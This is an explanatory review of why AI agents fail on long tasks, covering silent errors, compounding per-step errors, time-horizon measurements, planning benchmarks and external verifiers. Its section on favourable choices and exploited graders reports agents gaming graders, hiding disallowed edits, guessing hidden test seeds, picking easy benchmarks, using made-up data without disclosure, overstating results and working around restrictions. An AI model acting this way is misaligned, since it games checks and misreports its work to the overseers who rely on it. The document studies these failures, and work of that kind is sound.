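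| Wrong computation | Its script runs but assigns the counts to the wrong images. |
| Missed resource limit | It starts a ten-hour training run with six hours left. |
| Stopping too early | It submits a pipeline with a 15% error after one hour out of six. |

Failures can also be loud or silent. A loud failure ends in an error message, a crash or no result, while a silent one ends in a plausible but wrong result. Loud failures usually do little damage. *NS-Copilot* (2026) describes an agent for neuroscience data whose scripts failed with an explicit error in 25 of 325 attempts, not counting scripts that ran out of time. About two thirds of these errors were coding mistakes, such as a wrong variable name, and the rest came from importing a library that the environment didn't allow. The agent lost one candidate to each failure and went on to the next.

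### Incomplete fixes and wrong diagnoses

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, built a system that reads the records of an agent's runs and revises the agent's harness in response. They tested it with three backbones on 55 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The failed repairs fell into these groups:

| Failure | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | 62% | The agent edited the right region but covered only one of several places that needed the repair. |
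| Wrong diagnosis | 19% | It misread the cause and edited the wrong file or the wrong level of the code. |
| No edit | 6% | It never attempted a repair. |
| Mismatched edit | 5% | Its edit didn't match the text of the file. |
| Budget exhausted | 4% | It ran out of steps or tokens. |

After each round, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a short summary of each task's record, with the outcome, a failure category and supporting excerpts. These failure labels are rough. For example, an agent that repairs only one of three affected functions has made an incomplete fix, but it may have done so because it misunderstood the cause.

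The 62% also reflects weak models more than strong ones. Before any revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 13 of the 55 issues unsolved, GPT-5.4 left 30, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B left 42. The agents attempted the same issues in every round, so an issue that an agent never solved could count several times.

The mix of failures depends heavily on the task. On GAIA's web research questions, 39% of failures occurred because the agent couldn't get usable text from a source, and 33% were reasoning errors. In a simulated household, 89% came from searching in a poor order or running out of steps. In customer-service dialogues, the most common failure, at 28%, was acting too soon, such as issuing a refund before checking that the customer qualified.

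Chen and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by revising the harness, for instance with prompts that encourage broader repairs. With GPT-5.4, the share of solved issues rose from 45.5% to 63.6% after three rounds of revision, then fell to 50.9% after two more. The revisions were based on these same issues, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. The revisions also require a capable underlying model. With the most useful kinds of revision, the two stronger models solved around 40% to 50% of the issues the revision targeted, while Qwen3.5-9B solved about 5%.

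### Misread tasks

Few of the failures in these data involved outright misreading. Agents misinterpreted an ambiguous question in 6% of the failures on GAIA, and a company policy in 13% of those in customer service.

An agent can also understand a task at the start and then handle a change badly. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified. When the agent reached the relevant code, a program inserted a small harmful edit with a message attributing it to the user, up to three times per run. Across nine models, the share of solved issues fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and the agent had kept the conflicting code in 63.3% of the failed runs.

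Some of these may not have been mistakes. If a technician changes the minimum area from 30 to 300 pixels while the agent is working, and says so, a careful colleague would ask why before changing it back. The benchmark gives no credit for asking, because it only checks whether the tests pass. The problem may also have largely disappeared in better models. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1.3, which is little more than run-to-run variation could produce. Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5 points.

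### From a crash to a wrong count

Fixing an obvious failure can introduce a silent one. On the nuclei job, the agent's first script crashed on the 16-bit images. The agent could stop the crash by converting them to 8 bits, rescaling each image so that its brightest pixel becomes 255, the highest 8-bit value.

But 45 of the laboratory's 300 images contain a reflection four times as bright as anything else. In those images, the conversion compresses the tissue's brightness values into the darkest quarter of the range, and the model finds only 80 of about 200 nuclei. The remaining steps remove small objects as usual and count the rest.

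The agent then validates the pipeline on 30 hand-counted images. The person who counted them had picked clean ones without reflections, so the error is a respectable 6%. Ignoring that ordinary error, the final count is

$$255 \times 200 + 45 \times 80 = 54{,}600$$

instead of 60,000, or 9% too low. If reflections are more common on slides from one group of patients, the laboratory may also find a difference between groups that doesn't exist.

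Running the pipeline again would give the same count, and so would validating it on more clean images. Someone who drew the outlines over ten randomly chosen images would have a $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%$ chance of seeing at least one bad one, or 96% with 20 images.

### How common silent errors are

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR, an existing data-analysis agent, on 1,054 tasks. DS-STAR checks and revises its plan as it works, but 580 of its runs scored zero. Of these, 405 (69.8%) delivered a wrong answer that looked normal, and only 84 delivered nothing.

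In one run, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it didn't specify how to match the rows, so it produced a table of all 25 combinations. In another, the agent lost a year of data when it joined two tables. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an error that is harder to spot, in which the agent's explanation listed trial accounts as excluded but its query included them. *DSAEval* (2026) describes final reports that contain results unsupported by any executed code.

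Silent errors are sometimes a minority of failures. In *CausalVerify* (2026), seven models wrote code for 700 statistical analyses, and 340 failed. In 274 of those, the model wrote no usable code or the code crashed. The other 66 ran but gave wrong results, and 15 of these reported no effect at all, which a user would notice.

The difference probably depends on how often a model's code crashes. Claude Opus's code ran without crashing 94 times and was right 88 times. Assuming 100 analyses per model, 6 of its 12 failures were silent, meaning that the code ran but the result was wrong. Across all the models, a fifth of failures were silent. Better models crash less and make fewer silent errors, but silent errors may make up a larger share of their failures.

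Code can pass its tests and still have a security flaw. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 of these silent failures. The datasets focused on security, so the rate in ordinary software may be lower.

Silent errors can also last a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents in eight weeks of running one agent system for a real user, some of which went undetected for weeks. In a typical case, an internal error message ended up in the model's prompt, and the model turned it into a coherent but false answer. The longest-lasting faults were between components rather than inside complicated ones, such as a mismatch between the deployed program and the version in the code repository.

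Yan and colleagues tested automatic checks as a remedy. Their system, RADAR, compares each proposed operation with what it has already recorded about the data. If a complete list of a column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the real values. It also rejects a join between two tables if the agent hasn't specified how to match the rows.

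With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289 and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. Errors in transforming data dropped from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but errors in choosing the right data only dropped from 17.6% to 15.6%. That makes sense, because a program can detect a missing join condition much more easily than a wrong definition of revenue. RADAR also searches files differently from DS-STAR, so the checks don't account for all of the improvement, but silent errors rose when Yan and colleagues switched the checks off.

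### When the agent's own tests are too easy

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' solutions work on cases other than those they were tested on. Fourteen models each made eight attempts at 26 engineering tasks, from speeding up databases to designing an aircraft. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers scored the final work on both the cases the agent had been given and hidden ones.

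Agents scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, though they had expected a gap of 5.5 points. One in seven software attempts passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to speed up an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, but tuned it to the practice programs instead.

Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's design. Two tasks test solutions on new machines or in new regions, and without them the gap is 12 points. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks that frontier agents already did well on, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

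Telling the agents to check more carefully didn't help. On two tasks, the researchers gave finished runs another hour and told some agents to keep a change only if it improved their score on the provided cases. These agents left their solution unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, but their hidden scores were no better (a difference of −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 1.7). When a solution's hidden score fell during the extra hour, its score on the provided cases had nearly always held steady or risen.

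The score on the provided cases did help in choosing among attempts. Picking the best of eight by this score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice. The provided cases were most informative when they closely resembled the hidden ones. On five tasks where both sets were drawn the same way, the gap between the two scores was at most 3.1 points. This is a reason for the laboratory to hand-count a random sample of images instead of choosing clean ones.

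### Resource limits and early stopping

In the same study, 91% of runs ended because the agent submitted a final answer, not because time ran out. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of its allotted time, Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%, and Inkling, the weakest model, used 8%.

The stated time limit can matter even if the agent never reaches it. On the aircraft task, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. Stating a longer limit is an easy fix for some models but not all. GLM-5.3 worked for the same length of time on this task, and got the same score, whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

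Extra time helps less after the agent has finished. On two other tasks, one more hour in a new session added only half a point. Kenia and colleagues also list ending training too early among the reasons agents fail at medical imaging. In those cases, a later deadline may help the agent less than knowing that the model is still improving.

### Two rejected research papers

Agents also used their time poorly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They had to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about how to describe and control a language model's "personas" and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use in each six-day run.

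The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers with code to reproduce the results. People had to fix a bug in the harness. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

The original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1. They objected to small, hand-picked or artificial data, unclear writing, and conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would help, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

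The agents' initial ideas were good, and both reviewers recognised them as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. In the second run, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed the search, although it had 110 hours left. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-use budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues had also given the agents AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. When one outside AI reviewer was more generous, the agents gave its verdict too much weight. The harsher AI reviews may not reflect good judgement either, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about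 these two papers.

A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had a similar result, but the agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged them to present a failed search as a negative finding. Even so, the objections are specific, and the reviewers' preference for their own methods can't explain the artificial data or the unused budget.

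### Favourable choices, leaked data and exploited graders

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make their papers more attractive. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. By contrast, the agents in Epoch AI's test overstated their results.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, set traps for two older research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task of classifying strings of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen it before, and tested for four kinds of misconduct:

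- **Choosing easy benchmarks:** When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best known scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were.
- **Using test data in training:** The researchers made some of the test labels wrong, so that a suspiciously high score would reveal a leak. They found no leaks. However, both systems sometimes replaced the data with a small subset or with data they had made up, and didn't always disclose this in the paper.
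- **Choosing favourable metrics:** Neither system deliberately reported only the flattering metric, but their choices were arbitrary and sometimes depended on the order in which the prompt listed the metrics.
- **Selecting results by test score:** The researchers took five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the best one in training now looked worst on the test. Both systems tended to favour experiments with high test scores, even if the training and validation results were poor.

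These problems are hard to find in a finished paper. A language model given only the paper judged whether the research was flawed with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code. Keeping the full record of a run therefore makes these problems easier to find, though the model still misjudged about one case in four.

An agent can also attack the grader. Cole and colleagues had language models read all 2,912 runs in their study, and counted only the findings that people confirmed. In 38 runs (1.3%), the agent tried to get a score without doing the intended work. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. One agent edited a program that collects code changes so that it would hide changes the agent wasn't allowed to make. Another tried to guess the random seeds behind the hidden cases. The true number may be higher, because people didn't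 check the runs that the language models didn't flag.

The researchers computed the final score with a clean copy of the checking code, on a system separate from the agent. This worked well, since no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. However, eight of the 38 runs earned some points by exploiting weaknesses in the tasks themselves, such as by submitting stored copies of the public examples. The researchers set those scores to zero.

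Cheating rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define cheating differently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to a test file as cheating, even if the agent's answer is correct, but doesn't count reading the file. A study that only counted false passes would report a lower rate for the same runs. Agents may also break rules unrelated to a score. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

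An exploit can also come with a real improvement. On GAIA, Chen and colleagues' system detected that the agent's browser tool kept returning empty pages from Wikipedia, and added a tool that fetched the text directly. The share of solved questions rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the new successes were genuine, but in some the agent had exploited patterns in the format of accepted answers without looking anything up. The score alone didn't distinguish between the two. One round later, the system detected the problem in the run records and restricted the tool to questions where a second source could confirm the answer.

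## Why longer and harder tasks fail more often

Suppose an agent has to get $n$ steps right, and each step succeeds with probability $p$. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the result, the whole run succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

At 99% per step, a run of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, a run of 100 steps 37% and a run of 500 steps less than 1%. Solving for $n$ gives the longest task the agent can finish with a success rate of $s$:

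$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, an 80% chance for 22 steps and a 99% chance for a single step. At 99.9% per step, it can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, so a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

Repairing errors has the same effect. If the agent catches and fixes a share $c$ of its errors, then

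$$P = [1-(1-c)(1-p)]^n$$

With $c = 0.9$, the 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

The formula roughly explains why long tasks fail more often. But it assumes that errors are independent and that all steps are equally hard, and neither is true of real tasks.

### How real runs depart from the formula

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on synthetic tasks such as updating account balances, editing a string, or following a hidden chain of records one call at a time. A program checked every answer. A geometric curve like $p^n$ fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop at a threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

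On the hidden chain, however, several models got worse faster than the formula predicts. The predictions here square the success rate at 8 steps:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 75% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 44% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 44% | 0% |

The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. Even with so few runs, the drop for Qwen2.5-72B is unlikely to be due to chance.

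An agent may get worse during a run. In long runs, Mittal found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that gets one balance wrong will keep reporting wrong balances even if it does every later sum correctly.

All nine models are also old or small. A current agent would probably follow the chain by writing a short program, which worked very well in *ToolBottleneckBench*.

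Averages over many tasks tend to fall more slowly than $p^n$. Suppose half of a laboratory's jobs have steps that succeed 99.9% of the time, and the other half have steps that succeed 95% of the time:

| Steps | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Average | $p^n$ fitted to the 10-step average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 79% | 79% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 46% | 10% |

At 100 steps, nearly all the hard jobs fail but most of the easy ones still succeed. A similar difference between models may explain a discrepancy in Mittal's paper, which gives a mean accuracy per step of 0.61 but projects a success rate of 42% at eight steps. The formula gives $0.61^8$, or 2%. Projecting each model's success rate separately and then averaging would give a much higher figure, because the strong models would raise the average.

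At the same average error rate, clustered errors also raise the success rate. An agent with a 1% error rate whose errors always come ten in a row has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, because its errors are concentrated in a few runs. Clusters do more harm to an agent that relies on repairing its errors, since a confused agent is less likely to notice its mistakes.

### A reliability framework for long tasks

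Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by field and by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. They propose four measures:

- The reliability decay curve plots pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all $k$ attempts, against task length.
- The variance amplification factor is the variance of results on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones.
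- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit.
- The meltdown onset point is the step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly.

The partial-credit score adds up the weights $w_i$ of the subtasks the agent completed:

$$\text{GDS} = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a correct subtask and 0 otherwise, and the weights sum to 1. In a task to fix code that queries a database too often, an agent that finds the cause but can't repair it gets 0.25.

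The variance factor adds little information beyond the success rates. A pass/fail result has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 50%. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones, and these two rates alone give a factor of 2.4, close to the published 2.60. A high factor mostly shows that a model's success rate started near 100% and fell towards 50%, though Khanal and colleagues call it a sign of capability.

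The meltdown measure has a more serious problem. It calculates the entropy of the tools in the agent's last five calls,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool $i$, and it reports a meltdown when $H$ rises above 1.711 bits. Five calls exceed this threshold whenever they include at least four different tools, and never otherwise. An agent that lists a folder, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests could therefore count as melting down, while an agent stuck repeating one call would not. That may be why DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models, had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks (19% and 13%).

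The partial-credit scores are more useful. They average all ten models:

| Field | Under 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Agents' performance on document processing hardly fell as tasks got longer, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much work it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length takes 15 to 25. If each call succeeds 97% of the time, an agent has an 83% chance of completing 6 calls without a failure, but only a 54% chance of completing 20.

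The sharp drop in software pass rates also comes mostly from the weaker models. On software tasks of 30 minutes or more, Kimi K2.5 passed 82.3% and Llama 3.3 70B passed 12.1%. On document-processing tasks of that length, they passed 83.8% and 53.5%.

The harness's limit of 120,000 input tokens per run may also have contributed. If the harness counted the whole history again at every turn, and each turn added 1,000 tokens, a run would reach the limit at turn 15. Many software jobs but few document jobs would run that long.

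In Khanal and colleagues' full results, eight of the ten models succeeded on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes more often than $p^n$ predicts, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the shortest tasks and $n$ is how many times as long the task is. They treat these tasks as four times as long as ones under five minutes, so the formula predicts $p^4$. The average success rate was 50.5%, compared with a prediction of about 46%. These results don't support their conclusion that success falls faster than $p^n$, for which they give two weaker models as examples.

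Many of the failures also came too early for accumulated errors to explain them, so the long tasks were apparently harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of its runs on the longest.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also measures tasks by how long they take a person. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate,

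$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

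Horizons grew so quickly in 2026 that METR began to run out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

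*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update for METR with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take humans about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the figures for how long the tasks take humans are still estimates.

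The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR's data also show that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of them.

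Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. By contrast, if every minute carried the same risk of failure, an agent that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

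### OpenAI's results on its own research tasks

Success rates from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports a 79% success rate for checking training runs but a 75% failure rate for complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Inference code is probably harder than spotting a run that has gone wrong because it has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system all at once.

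In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google.

Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to each task and so need longer than an employee who already knows the code. This difference is unlikely to account for the full factor of 33. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

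OpenAI's numbers are hard to reconcile with $p^n$ as well. If agents succeed 80% of the time at 16 minutes, and every extra minute carries the same risk, then at three hours they should succeed

$$0.8^{180/16} \approx 8\%$$

of the time. They actually succeeded on 46% of tasks of about that length. The likeliest explanation is that many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or missing context, while many long ones are straightforward.

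Tasks that call for judgement are harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks like these, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them.

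### When finding the plan is the hard part

A short task can still be hard if the agent has to find the right order of steps. Classical planning, an old branch of AI, makes this precise. A state $s$ is a set of facts. An action $a$ has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes:

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a), \qquad \text{if } \text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$$

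A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where all the goals are true.

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. An agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block or its destination. It could move C to the table and put A on B, which achieves half the goal. But then it can't put B on C without taking A off again. The shortest plan takes three moves, and the agent has to see that it should move A last, after putting C on the table and B on C.

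Engineering has similar traps. If the laboratory's agent denoises the images and then deletes the originals to free disk space, it can't try a weaker filter later.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Tower of Hanoi follows a simple repeating rule. It also appears all over the web, so the model may have remembered the solution.

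*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, on block-stacking problems. It solved 97.8% of problems with three to five blocks, but only 23.6% of larger ones that needed at least 20 steps. If the small problems took about eight steps on average and the large ones thirty, a constant success rate per step ($p^n$) would predict about 92% for the large ones. Either the individual steps must have become harder, or the model cut its reasoning short.

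Valmeekam and colleagues also renamed the actions and facts so that the words no longer suggested blocks, but kept the logic the same. The model's success rate on the small problems fell to 52.8%. A conventional planning program would do equally well on both versions, because it uses only the rules.

Newer models have closed much of this gap. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave three models problems from a recent planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. All three models did worse when the researchers replaced the names in the problems with meaningless ones, though the drop was smaller than in earlier tests. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these results probably understate what models of late 2026 can do.

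### When the agent already has the plan

An agent can also fail while carrying out a correct plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. At each turn, the model had to look up certain words in a table and add their numbers to a running total. Models that were nearly perfect on a single turn still lost accuracy over many turns, though larger models stayed accurate for longer.

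The researchers then filled the history with wrong answers, and the models made more new errors. Because the researchers controlled the errors in the history, this is better evidence that past errors cause new ones than the falling accuracy Mittal reported. Making the models larger didn't solve the problem, but reasoning before each answer largely did. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn.

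Keeping track of the current state is part of the difficulty. On the nuclei job, an agent might rescale the images' brightness, forget, and do it again an hour later. When Mittal shortened the history but still passed on the current state, success fell more steeply as the number of steps grew than it did with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text. But the shortened version also removed the agent's earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that long histories are harmless.

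Giving agents a notepad did not help either. Khanal and colleagues let agents write notes that the harness added to every prompt. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, none of the ten models improved, and Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell by 0.14. Writing notes used up some of the agents' limited steps and tokens. A notepad may be more useful in a run that lasts for days.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave a small model the rule for Tower of Hanoi and had it work out one move per call, with only the current position in the prompt. They chose each move by a vote across several calls. The system completed a 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

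Voting reduces errors because independent answers are rarely wrong together. If three independent answers are each right 99% of the time, at least two will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. Voting doesn't help with errors the model makes every time, such as misreading the task, and it requires a job that someone can divide into tiny steps in advance.

### Late feedback and uncertain costs

An error costs more if the agent discovers it late. Suppose an agent has a 99% success rate per step, checks its work after every block of steps, and redoes the whole block if it finds an error. With blocks of $m$ steps, an $n$-step task takes $n/p^m$ steps on average:

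| Check after every | 100-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 101 steps | 505 steps |
| 10 steps | 111 | 553 |
| 100 steps | 273 | 1,366 |
| Task, at the end | 273 | about 76,000 |

Feedback in machine learning often comes late, because a mistake in preparing the data may only show up after hours of training. An agent can get results sooner by testing on a small sample first, but early results can be misleading, as when AMID dropped slow-starting networks on its ultrasound task. Slow feedback also makes agents harder to train. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has worked well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

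Agents also find it hard to plan a budget when the cost of a task varies from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp(-\overline{CV})$$

where $CV$ is the standard deviation of a resource, such as time or money, divided by its mean, and the bar denotes an average over resources. If costs typically vary by half their mean, the score is 0.61. Princeton University's summary of the study's findings reports low scores on this measure, with token use varying widely between runs of the same task. An agent that can't predict whether an experiment will take one hour or four may start it with two hours left, or stop early to be safe.

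### Does an agent need an external verifier?

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model should propose plans and a separate, sound program should check them. Such a program is easy to write for a classical plan. It goes through the actions in order, confirming each one's preconditions before applying it, and checks the goals at the end. This takes a single pass, even when finding the plan took an enormous search.

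Older models provided good evidence for this view. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that GPT-4 did worse on puzzles and planning when it criticised its own answers, and much better when a correct program checked them. Just asking GPT-4 for another answer each time the program rejected one brought most of the benefit.

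The main argument against the claim that language models can't plan is that newer models check their own work. They trace through a plan before answering and backtrack when a move is blocked. GPT-5 matched a conventional planner without an outside checker, so the claim is out of date, at least for problems of the size tested.

The case for a separate checker is still strong, because a model checking its own answer can miss the same things it missed when writing it. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate per step, and half of its errors are slips and half are misunderstandings. If it catches 90% of the slips but none of the misunderstandings, its error rate falls only to 0.55%, and it completes a 100-step task 58% of the time. If it caught 90% of all its errors, it would succeed 90% of the time. In *OWE-Bench*, agents underestimated how much worse their work would do on hidden cases, and telling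 them to check more carefully didn't help. Researchers at Princeton University likewise report that agents have become better at judging their overall success rate, but often not at predicting which tasks they will fail.

A checker also determines whether dividing a long task into short segments helps. Every segment has to succeed, so without a checker the whole task would succeed less often than a single segment, although Khanal and colleagues suggest that splitting would make the two rates equal. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so it would complete four such segments in a row $0.929^4$, or 74%, of the time, which is below its 79.8% on the longest tasks. With a reliable check after each segment and one independent retry of any that fails, the figure would be 98%.

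### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics shows what agents can do when a program can check every step exactly. In a language such as Lean, a proof is code, and the computer accepts it only if each step follows from the previous ones.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the company's account, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff took 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

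Suppose a proof has 10,000 lemmas (smaller results that the main proof needs), and an agent proves each one correctly half the time. Without a checker, the chance of getting them all right is $p^n = 0.5^{10{,}000}$, which is practically zero. If a computer checks each lemma's proof, the agent can retry each lemma until it passes, and the whole proof takes about 20,000 attempts. The work then grows in proportion to the number of lemmas, and agents can prove different lemmas at the same time without relying on one another's unchecked work.

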